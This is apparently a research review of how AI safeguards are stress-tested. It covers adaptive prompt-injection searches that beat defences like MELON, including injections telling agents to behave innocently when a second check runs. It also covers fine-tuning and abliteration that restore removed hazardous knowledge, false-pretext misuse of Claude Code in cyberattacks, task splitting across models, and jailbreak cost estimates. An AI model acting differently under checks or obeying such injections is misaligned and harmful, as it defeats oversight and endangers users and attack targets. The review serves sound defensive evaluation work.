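The tests took place in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent reads messages and uses tools. AgentDojo comes with a standard injection template, so Nasr and colleagues could compare a fixed attack with their search on the same tasks:

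| Success rate (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

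The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who added any of these defences to it and ran the standard test would have seen a perfect score that had nothing to do with the defence. On Gemini, the fixed attack made PIGuard and MELON look perfect, but the search broke PIGuard 71% of the time and MELON 89% of the time.

Some of the defences helped. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but made almost no difference on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe that more queries or several parallel searches would also overcome GPT-5 Mini.

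Defences that train a model on known attacks had similar weaknesses. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that come closer to success, to train a model to attack the circuit breakers that Scale AI's human testers had attacked in 2024. The model broke the defence on every request. The researchers conclude that resistance to a fixed set of examples doesn't carry over to an attacker who can look for new ones.

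### How much does knowing the defence help?

Unlike a fixed list of attacks, an adaptive attacker can use feedback from the defended system and knowledge of how the defence works. The tests of MELON come closest to separating the effects of these two advantages.

MELON first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then reruns the agent, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls in the second run, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the tool results as containing an injection.

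Against Llama 3.3 70B defended by MELON, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full details of MELON, it soon produced injections that told the agent to behave innocently if it was only summarising. These succeeded 95% of the time.

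Feedback was enough to defeat MELON in most cases, and knowledge of the defence let the attacker succeed in about four-fifths of the rest. These proportions come from one defence on one model and may differ elsewhere, but a developer who assumed the attacker knew nothing about MELON would have underestimated the risk.

Kerckhoffs's principle warns against this mistake. Auguste Kerckhoffs was writing about military ciphers in 1883, but designs are still hard to keep secret. People publish them, employees take them to new jobs, and attackers can work them out by experimenting. A good cipher instead relies on a key, which its owner can replace if it leaks and which has too many possible values for anyone to guess. MELON's secret is more like a design than a key, because an attacker who knows there will be a second run with a summary doesn't need to guess the exact wording.

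The attacker also moves second, as Nasr and colleagues put it in the title of their paper. The developer has to choose a defence before knowing what attackers will try, and attackers can then study it for as long as it is in use.

### Is an unlimited budget a fair test?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. One can object that few practical defences would withstand such an attacker. A lock that a professional can pick in an hour still stops most burglars, and a developer may only need to make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

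Their own results give this objection some support. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working injection when there was no defence, and 46 against PIGuard. These medians leave out the tasks where the search never succeeded, so they understate the added difficulty. But PIGuard also reduced the share of normal tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

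How much it would deter an attacker to need 46 queries instead of 13 depends on whether a provider sees them. Beyer and colleagues point out that providers can easily notice long runs of nearly identical prompts, which is a particular weakness of Best-of-N. But someone planning to inject instructions into a stranger's email assistant can practise unseen on their own copy of the assistant.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but they don't count it as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day. They also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which claim a test should support. Showing that a defence cannot be broken requires testing it against an attacker with every advantage. Showing that attacks take too many resources requires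 measuring those resources, which a success rate at a single budget doesn't do. A developer making this second claim should report attack success rates at several budgets and state what the attacker knew.

A high cost is less reassuring for a developer who wants to know how the model itself might behave. It shows that harmful responses are hard to find by that method, but the model could still produce them.

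### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Although nobody told the participants which defences might be in place, they broke every challenge.

In 29 scenarios, the competition participants and the automated search faced the same task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while the participants succeeded in all of them. However, a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people worked on each one, whereas the search ran only once. Repeating the search from different starting points might have closed some of the gap.

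Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also chose how much effort to put into each scenario. The result is good evidence that a large group of motivated people finds weaknesses that one automated search misses, but weak evidence that a typical red-teamer beats the search.

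Automated attackers have changed a great deal since then. In 2026, several research groups had AI agents run the whole process of forming an idea, writing an attack, testing it and revising the idea. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites the code of an attack strategy instead of individual prompts, using only ordinary API access to models.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, each tested with three open models. Before each attack, the attacking agent had to write down why the attack should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. It kept an explanation only after several tests supported it. The agent then got one attempt at each new task, with no feedback. It succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods, an adapted version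 of AutoRISE.

The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Mao and colleagues' attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 during the search, while the other methods used Qwen 3.7 Max. Replaying the attacks that came with the three test sets worked surprisingly well, averaging about 37%. That was more than any of the five other methods, and on one test set the replayed attacks slightly beat the new agent. Fixed attacks can therefore still be useful when a developer hasn't defended against them.

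The success rate during the search was a poor guide to what the agent had learned. When Mao and colleagues removed the part of the system that criticised its explanations, success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new tasks fell by almost 18 percentage points.

*Claudini*, in which agents designed better gradient attacks, argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum test for any new defence. But its agents still depended heavily on human work, and did much worse when they started with only GCG instead of a library of 33 published methods. The paper also cites an earlier test in which the best agents broke 75% of defences written as training exercises but only 21% of those from real research.

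AI agents may already be much faster than human red teamers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a 2025 set of 70 red-teaming challenges. Leading models solved up to 61% of them, and on difficult challenges they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. Speed matters to developers who release a new version every few weeks and can't organise a competition each time.

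*Agent Hacks Agents* and *Claudini* mainly compare automated methods with each other, so they don't establish whether agents now find more than people do. Nasr and colleagues measured a human lead over a search using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Much stronger models are now available, and that lead may already have disappeared.

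## What can be learned by letting the attacker alter the model?

All the main attacks described so far change only the model's input. An attacker who has the weights can also change the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) call this model tampering and compare it with attacks on the input.

### Changing a model's activity or its weights

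As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them on to the next layer. One kind of tampering changes these numbers while the model is running. If *h* is the activity at some layer, the attacker replaces it with

h′ = h + δ,

and uses gradients to find a δ that makes harmful answers likely. The attacker can even do this at the point where the model first converts tokens into numbers. Unlike GCG, this attack can move in tiny steps, as with the pixels of an image. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal once the attacker stops adding δ.

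The other kind of tampering changes the weights. Usually the attacker fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new examples. Given a collection of harmful requests with full answers, the attacker starts from the original weights θ and looks for new weights θ′ that reduce

L(θ′) = −Σ log p_θ′(answer | request).

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA, which needs less compute, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Attackers can also delete some weights, or edit them to suppress the "refusal direction", a technique known as abliteration.

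Tampering is a real threat to open and stolen models, and also to closed models that companies let their customers fine-tune. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says many users are unlikely to have the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but raises concerns about highly motivated attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights.

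Nobody can try every prompt, so testers also have a reason to tamper with closed models that no outsider can alter. Che and colleagues propose stressing models in much the same way that engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect. In theory, the worst behavior that tampering can produce is at least as bad as the worst that prompts can produce. But a particular fine-tuning run may still achieve less than a particular prompt, so Che and colleagues compared the two experimentally.

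### Recovering knowledge that developers tried to remove

The researchers used eight "unlearning" methods to try to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks on each. Five attacks changed only the input, including GCG, PAIR and a prompt written by a person. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two of these changed its internal activity, one deleted weights, and three used different kinds of fine-tuning.

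To measure the models' knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a test with four possible answers to each question. Its questions cover topics related to biological weapons but are meant to be fairly harmless themselves. These are the results for the original model and the best version from four of the methods, with a separate score for how well the model could hold a conversation:

| Score (%) | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
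|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 |
| RR (circuit breakers) | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 |

RR is the circuit-breaker method that Scale AI's testers attacked in conversation, applied here to knowledge instead of refusals. Random guessing would score 25%, so the drop from 70% to 26% removed 44 of the model's 45 points above chance. The best input attack restored 2 of those 44 points (about 5%), while the best tampering attack restored 40 (about 91%).

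One can also estimate how many answers the model knew. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its score is

a = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (a − 0.25)/0.75.

On this assumption, the original model had the knowledge to answer 60% of the questions. For the RR model, that share seemed to be 1% before the attacks, 4% under the best input attack and 55% under the best tampering attack. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

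However, the assumption of blind guessing is too simple for this test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Tampering may therefore have restored some test-taking skill as well as biology knowledge, although that strategy alone scores well below 66%.

TAR held up best, but only because its developers' method had badly damaged the model. The model's conversation score of 12 means it often had trouble writing fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value.

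The fine-tuning attacks also worked quickly. Each used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, yet all the unlearning methods that had kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of their protection. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

### Does tampering predict what unknown prompts can do?

A developer of a closed model cares less about the 66% than whether somebody will eventually find a prompt that works. Che and colleagues used their five input attacks to stand in for such unknown prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two hostile fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack.

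The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack it had kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but testers can't treat that estimate as a guaranteed upper limit, because the attack did better on the other five models.

An estimate can also be so cautious that it is hard to use. The 66% for RR is more than twice the success rate of the best known input attack. Gentler forms of tampering better predicted which models were weaker against prompts. The success rates of deleting weights, fine-tuning on harmless text, and changing internal activity all tended to rise with those of the input attacks. The correlations were weaker for the Institute's secret attack, but deleting weights and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with it.

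Che and colleagues also checked whether the 11 attacks exploited separate weaknesses. They made a table of how much each attack raised each model's score, then used principal component analysis, which finds a few numbers that can reproduce most of a larger table. Three numbers per model accounted for 89% of the variation. Eleven unrelated weaknesses wouldn't produce this pattern, so the attacks probably rely on related mechanisms. But the most important of the three numbers seemed to separate the two hostile fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, so the attacks that gave the most cautious estimates were also the least like prompt attacks.

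The 65 models are far from independent cases, because all came from the same original and most were saved at different points in the same eight training runs. A smaller test used nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and input attacks, though nine models may be too few to reveal one. The input attacks also had to use the same prompt for every question, which kept them from simply forcing the right answer but may have weakened them. Better searches for prompts could lower the count of 64 out of 65.

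### Models that never learned the material

The fine-tuning attacks trained the models on biology papers, so they might have taught new biology instead of recovering knowledge the models already had. A single step on 64 examples could hardly teach a whole subject, but giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge is a better check.

O'Brien and colleagues built such models by removing documents about hazardous biology from the training data and then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. The models did as well on unrelated tests as a model trained on unfiltered data.

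The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. In another experiment, the researchers used only ordinary Wikipedia articles on other subjects. The circuit-breaker models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models didn't improve. Those articles can't have taught the circuit-breaker models specialised virology, so the models must still have had the knowledge.

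The filtered models could still use information they were given, and they did well when a question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers made it harder for them to use the summary, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an attacker may gain little from the model, since a person with the documents could simply read them.

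They also doubt that 10,000 steps is a large barrier, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. But the attacker would also need suitable training data, and getting it may be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

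Maiwald and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that work with proteins instead of language. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of those proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored their performance. Fine-tuning even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost no more than about $80. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a reason they could release the weights.

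### How the assumed attacker affects tests of tampering

Developers have also tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

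Hossain and colleagues accepted a setting only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack could appear successful even if it ruined the model. Full fine-tuning for maximum harmfulness lowered one Qwen model's score on the test from 59% to 18%. A model that scores so low is unlikely to help a criminal much, even if it never refuses.

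With the limit in place, at least one attack raised each model's harmfulness above 0.74, including five models with special defences. In 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to comply when a jailbreak accompanies the request. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

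The defences look much better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. Against this limited attack, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced one Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no configuration of the two defences tested kept harmfulness below 0.82.

Training for longer can have a similar effect. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the data, at each of three training speeds. All 72 runs produced a model more harmful than the one the developer would have released, though one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks made models more harmful only by making them less capable. Each defence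 assumes a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly, but a real attacker with the weights decides how long to train.

Other defences are designed to resist only some attackers. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes protecting a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for example by freezing or encrypting it. Its threat model excludes anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains that part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Any resistance measured under this threat model applies only to attackers who fine-tune the model in the usual way.

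### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

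The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero and could be done without lowering the model's scores on general tests. For biology, they then trained the model on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in which it could run commands on a computer.

The training made a large difference in biology. The released version scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the released version hadn't refused any of the tests, so removing refusals didn't improve its results, and the extra training helped only slightly. Neither version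 completed any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints.

Overall, the retrained model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" risk threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the threshold. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

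This is much better evidence about misuse of an open model than a count of refusals, because it tests something that a well-funded attacker could make. But it may underestimate what such an attacker could do. The specialist data was limited, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A released model also stays available as methods and tools improve, so a later attacker may do better than OpenAI could in 2025.

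OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it added little to the danger they already posed. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on this comparison, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a serious risk.

By 2026, outside groups were asking for such tests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, for example, recommends testing whether a model resists abliteration before its developer releases the weights.

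### Being able is different from being inclined

The released gpt-oss refused to answer questions about biological threats, and the retrained version answered them. Together, these results show that the original model had much of the relevant knowledge but was disposed not to share it in that test. The retrained version answered because its training rewarded compliance, so its answers are not evidence that the original would have complied if asked differently.

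For this reason, a successful tampering attack mainly shows what a model is able to do. Even that conclusion depends on how much the attacker changed. If a few training steps on Wikipedia articles bring out specialist knowledge, the model must already have had it. A long training run on specialist data may also have added knowledge. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the original model had learned, but hardly at all to someone worried about misuse of an open model, since the attacker ends up with a dangerous model either way.

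Harmless fine-tuning is a partial exception to the rule that tampering with a model reveals little about its dispositions. Hossain and colleagues found that it also made models more harmful, even though nobody had trained them to comply with harmful requests. The original refusals must have been fragile, which matters if customers will adapt the model for ordinary work. The exception is only partial because the harmful answers still come from an altered model.

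Changing a model's internal activity raises a similar problem, even though the weights stay the same, because it can put the model into a state that no text would produce. A successful attack may point to a weakness that some prompt could also exploit, but testers have to find that prompt and try it on the unaltered model before they can say that the model itself would behave that way.

Evaluators can separate these questions by testing several versions of a model. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied a version with no biological safeguards, one with only the outer filters switched off, and others with every safeguard in place. The first was suited to measuring what the model could do, and the second showed whether it would refuse without the filters. When SecureBio asked for help with evading screening, an early variant of the second version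 rarely refused, while the versions with full safeguards refused every time. OpenAI later supplied an updated variant that refused every such request without the filters.

### When a failed tampering attack is reassuring

If a prompt fails to get dangerous information out of a model, the model may lack it, may be refusing, or may need a different prompt. Hostile fine-tuning makes the last two explanations much less likely, because it trains the model to answer and doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. A failure after thousands of well-chosen training steps is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability than a failure after thousands of prompts.

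Testers still have to show that the attack could have succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues could do this because the same kind of training restored knowledge in their circuit-breaker models. The attacked model must also remain useful, since otherwise the attack may have failed only because the training broke the model. Even then, O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as only a lower bound on the worst case.

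This kind of reassurance works best for specialised knowledge, which a developer can try to keep out of the training data. If a model can't design a pathogen, it won't do so on its own, whatever its dispositions. Many other harmful behaviours, such as writing abuse or agreeing to a criminal's request, need no rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering the training data can't reliably prevent these. Almost any capable model could be trained to behave in these ways, so an attacker who can alter the model will nearly always succeed, and the test will reveal little about whether the unaltered model would behave that way.

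## Which attacker should be assumed when the question is real misuse?

Most people who want harmful help from a closed product can't alter the model behind it. They have an account and limited patience, and they can usually look for the same help elsewhere. To estimate the risk of real misuse, a developer needs to know what these people do and how often a successful jailbreak would lead to harm.

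### From a jailbreak to harm

A jailbreak causes harm only if four things happen:

1. Someone tries to get harmful help from the product.
2. They get an answer past all the safeguards before the provider bans them.
3. The answer is correct and gives them something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere.
4. They act on it and succeed.

If N people try in a year, the expected number of harmful incidents is

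H = N · p₂ · p₃ · p₄,

where p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the chances of completing steps 2, 3 and 4 for someone who has completed the earlier ones.

Testers often measure an attack success rate on the bare model, without filters, monitoring or bans. That rate covers only part of p₂. In an invented example, a jailbreak makes a bare model comply 90% of the time. One product using the model has a filter that stops 99% of the harmful answers, and the provider bans an account after five failed attempts. Each attempt has a 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% chance of success, so someone with one account has a 1 − 0.991⁵ = 4.4% chance of getting a harmful answer before the ban. A second product uses the same model with no filter or bans, and almost everyone who tries a few times gets a harmful answer.

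Suppose also that 1,000 people try, that 10% of those who get an answer learn something they couldn't have found elsewhere, and that 1% of that group go on to cause harm. The last column shows the result if the same help is freely available on the web.

| | Filter and bans | No filter or bans | No filter or bans, help available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
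| Get an answer | 44 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gain something new | 4.4 | 100 | 0 |
| Cause harm as a result | 0.044 | 1 | 0 |

The same 90% can therefore mean one extra incident a year, one in about 23 years (0.044 a year), or none. But a rare incident can still be a serious risk. At 0.044 incidents a year, the expected loss is about $220 a year if each incident is a $5,000 fraud, but about 44 deaths a year if each one kills 1,000 people.

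The protection in the first column could also fail easily. An attacker who opens ten accounts gets fifty attempts, which raises the chance of success from 4.4% to 36%. The calculation also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's. A jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. If the filter missed half of these answers instead of 1%, about 95% of attackers with a single account would succeed before the ban.

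*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) recommends testing safeguards separately as well as together, because a filter may add nothing if it fails on the same requests as the model. The paper also distinguishes the model from the product that people use and from the wider system, which includes the provider's monitoring and staff.

### What real attackers do

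*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, cites reports that a man used AI to plan a bombing, that the terrorist group Boko Haram used it in combat and daily operations, and that states used it in cyberattacks. It also mentions mass shootings, but its source for these is a claim in a lawsuit.

One of the cyberattacks got past a model's refusals without any unusual strings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless out of context.

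False pretexts are hard to counter because the same request can be legitimate or criminal. Anthropic notes that security professionals routinely break into systems and write code to exploit weaknesses. Their work is legitimate because of who they are and who authorised them, which a model usually cannot check from a message. Newer models aren't always better at handling false pretexts. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that in testing Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

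Many attackers can copy a pretext instead of inventing one. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared online from December 2022 to December 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Those models are now old, so copied prompts may work less well today.

Developers can report only the misuse they notice on their own services. They may miss a careful attacker, and they can't see someone running an open model at home. Their reports are therefore good evidence that attackers use pretexts and split up tasks, but weak evidence that attackers don't also use more technical methods.

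### Splitting a task between models

An attacker can also divide a task between several models. In *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt considered an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that complies with them but can't do the whole task. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless parts to the capable model and the easy, harmful parts to the weaker one.

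The researchers also automated this. The weak model wrote harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the harmful task. Together, the models produced harmful outputs such as insecure code and manipulative social media posts much more often than either did alone.

A red team could test the two models separately, find no successful attack on either, and still miss this route. The strong model never receives a harmful request, so the attacker doesn't need it to break its rules. Making it refuse more often would help only if it also refused many ordinary questions.

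Providers are more likely to notice the pattern if they look at more than one message. Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring whole sequences of actions and each user's behaviour over time, and detecting when one person operates many accounts. These measures don't let a provider see the parts that an attacker sends to another company or runs on an open model.

### Does a jailbreak make the answers worse?

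A jailbreak can count as successful even when the model's answer is wrong. Nikolić and colleagues introduced the term "jailbreak tax" in 2025 for the loss of answer quality that a jailbreak can cause. Because dangerous answers are hard to grade, they trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke the models. With the worst jailbreak, accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

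Small losses in accuracy can also matter when a task has many steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any one is wrong. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the whole plan is correct about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers per-step accuracy to 80%, the whole plan is correct only about 11% of the time. An expert might notice and fix the mistakes, so the lower accuracy protects best against people who know little about the subject.

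However, the tax may be disappearing as models become more capable. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* as evidence of this and advise against relying on the tax for safety. Their own tests checked whether answers were specific, relevant and detailed, but not whether they were accurate.

### What does the jailbreak add to other tools?

In June 2026, a disputed jailbreak led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw one of its most capable models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

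Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the government and described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak.

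Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Still, comparing models was the right kind of test for step 3 of the chain, because Fable 5 added little if an attacker could already get the same code from a weaker model.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with four criteria:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
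- breadth: how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same output today adds no capability, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

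But developers should be careful with this argument, because small increases in danger can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned about open models.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Attackers who fail with one model can try another. FAR.AI therefore compared the safeguards of several companies' models in July 2026, using the same attacks on each through its API. The requests were about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

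Timm and colleagues assembled the attacks from 67 components, which they took mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. The components included fictional scenarios, false claims of authority, encoded text and fixed follow-up messages. One set of attacks contained 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

To reduce costs, they tested each attack in three stages and dropped any that failed an early one. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. If it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set of 72, it counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

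They also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. Their imagined attacker draws candidates at random, tries each on eight requests, and discards it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests the survivors on about 100 requests and stops at the first that passes the 75% threshold. The expected cost is

cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · r,

where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test, V is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. The factor r raises the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick amount to fewer separate weaknesses than ten different tricks.

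Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs $0.02, 10% of candidates pass the first test, and 2% would pass both. Each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average, which cost $0.35. The attacker expects to go through 50 candidates, for a total of $17.50. If r is 2, the estimate becomes $35.

| | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak, random search | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
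|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206, except biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581, except biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline that Grok and Gemini could each be jailbroken for under $300 is based on an average, the total cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But the imagined attacker would pay more than $300 to jailbreak Gemini in any single domain. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

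For biology, the estimate was over $14,200 for all four models. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The full report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even among the expert's attacks.

Skill made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively.

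### What it means that two models "held"

None of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. An attack that worked on half of the requests, or reliably on a single task, wouldn't have counted as universal. A criminal who needs only one answer may not need a universal jailbreak.

The 1,000 random attacks were also a tiny sample of the more than 100 million combinations that Timm and colleagues' components allow. If none of 1,000 independent random draws succeeds, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations would. But 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000. The test therefore shows that universal jailbreaks of this kind are rare for these models, but it can't rule them out.

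The $14,200 figure comes from similar reasoning. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, finding it with their method would cost at least that much. A state or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford this. The estimate covers only the provider's charges for using the model and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. It leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts, so an amateur might spend much more, though an expert with a better method might spend much less.

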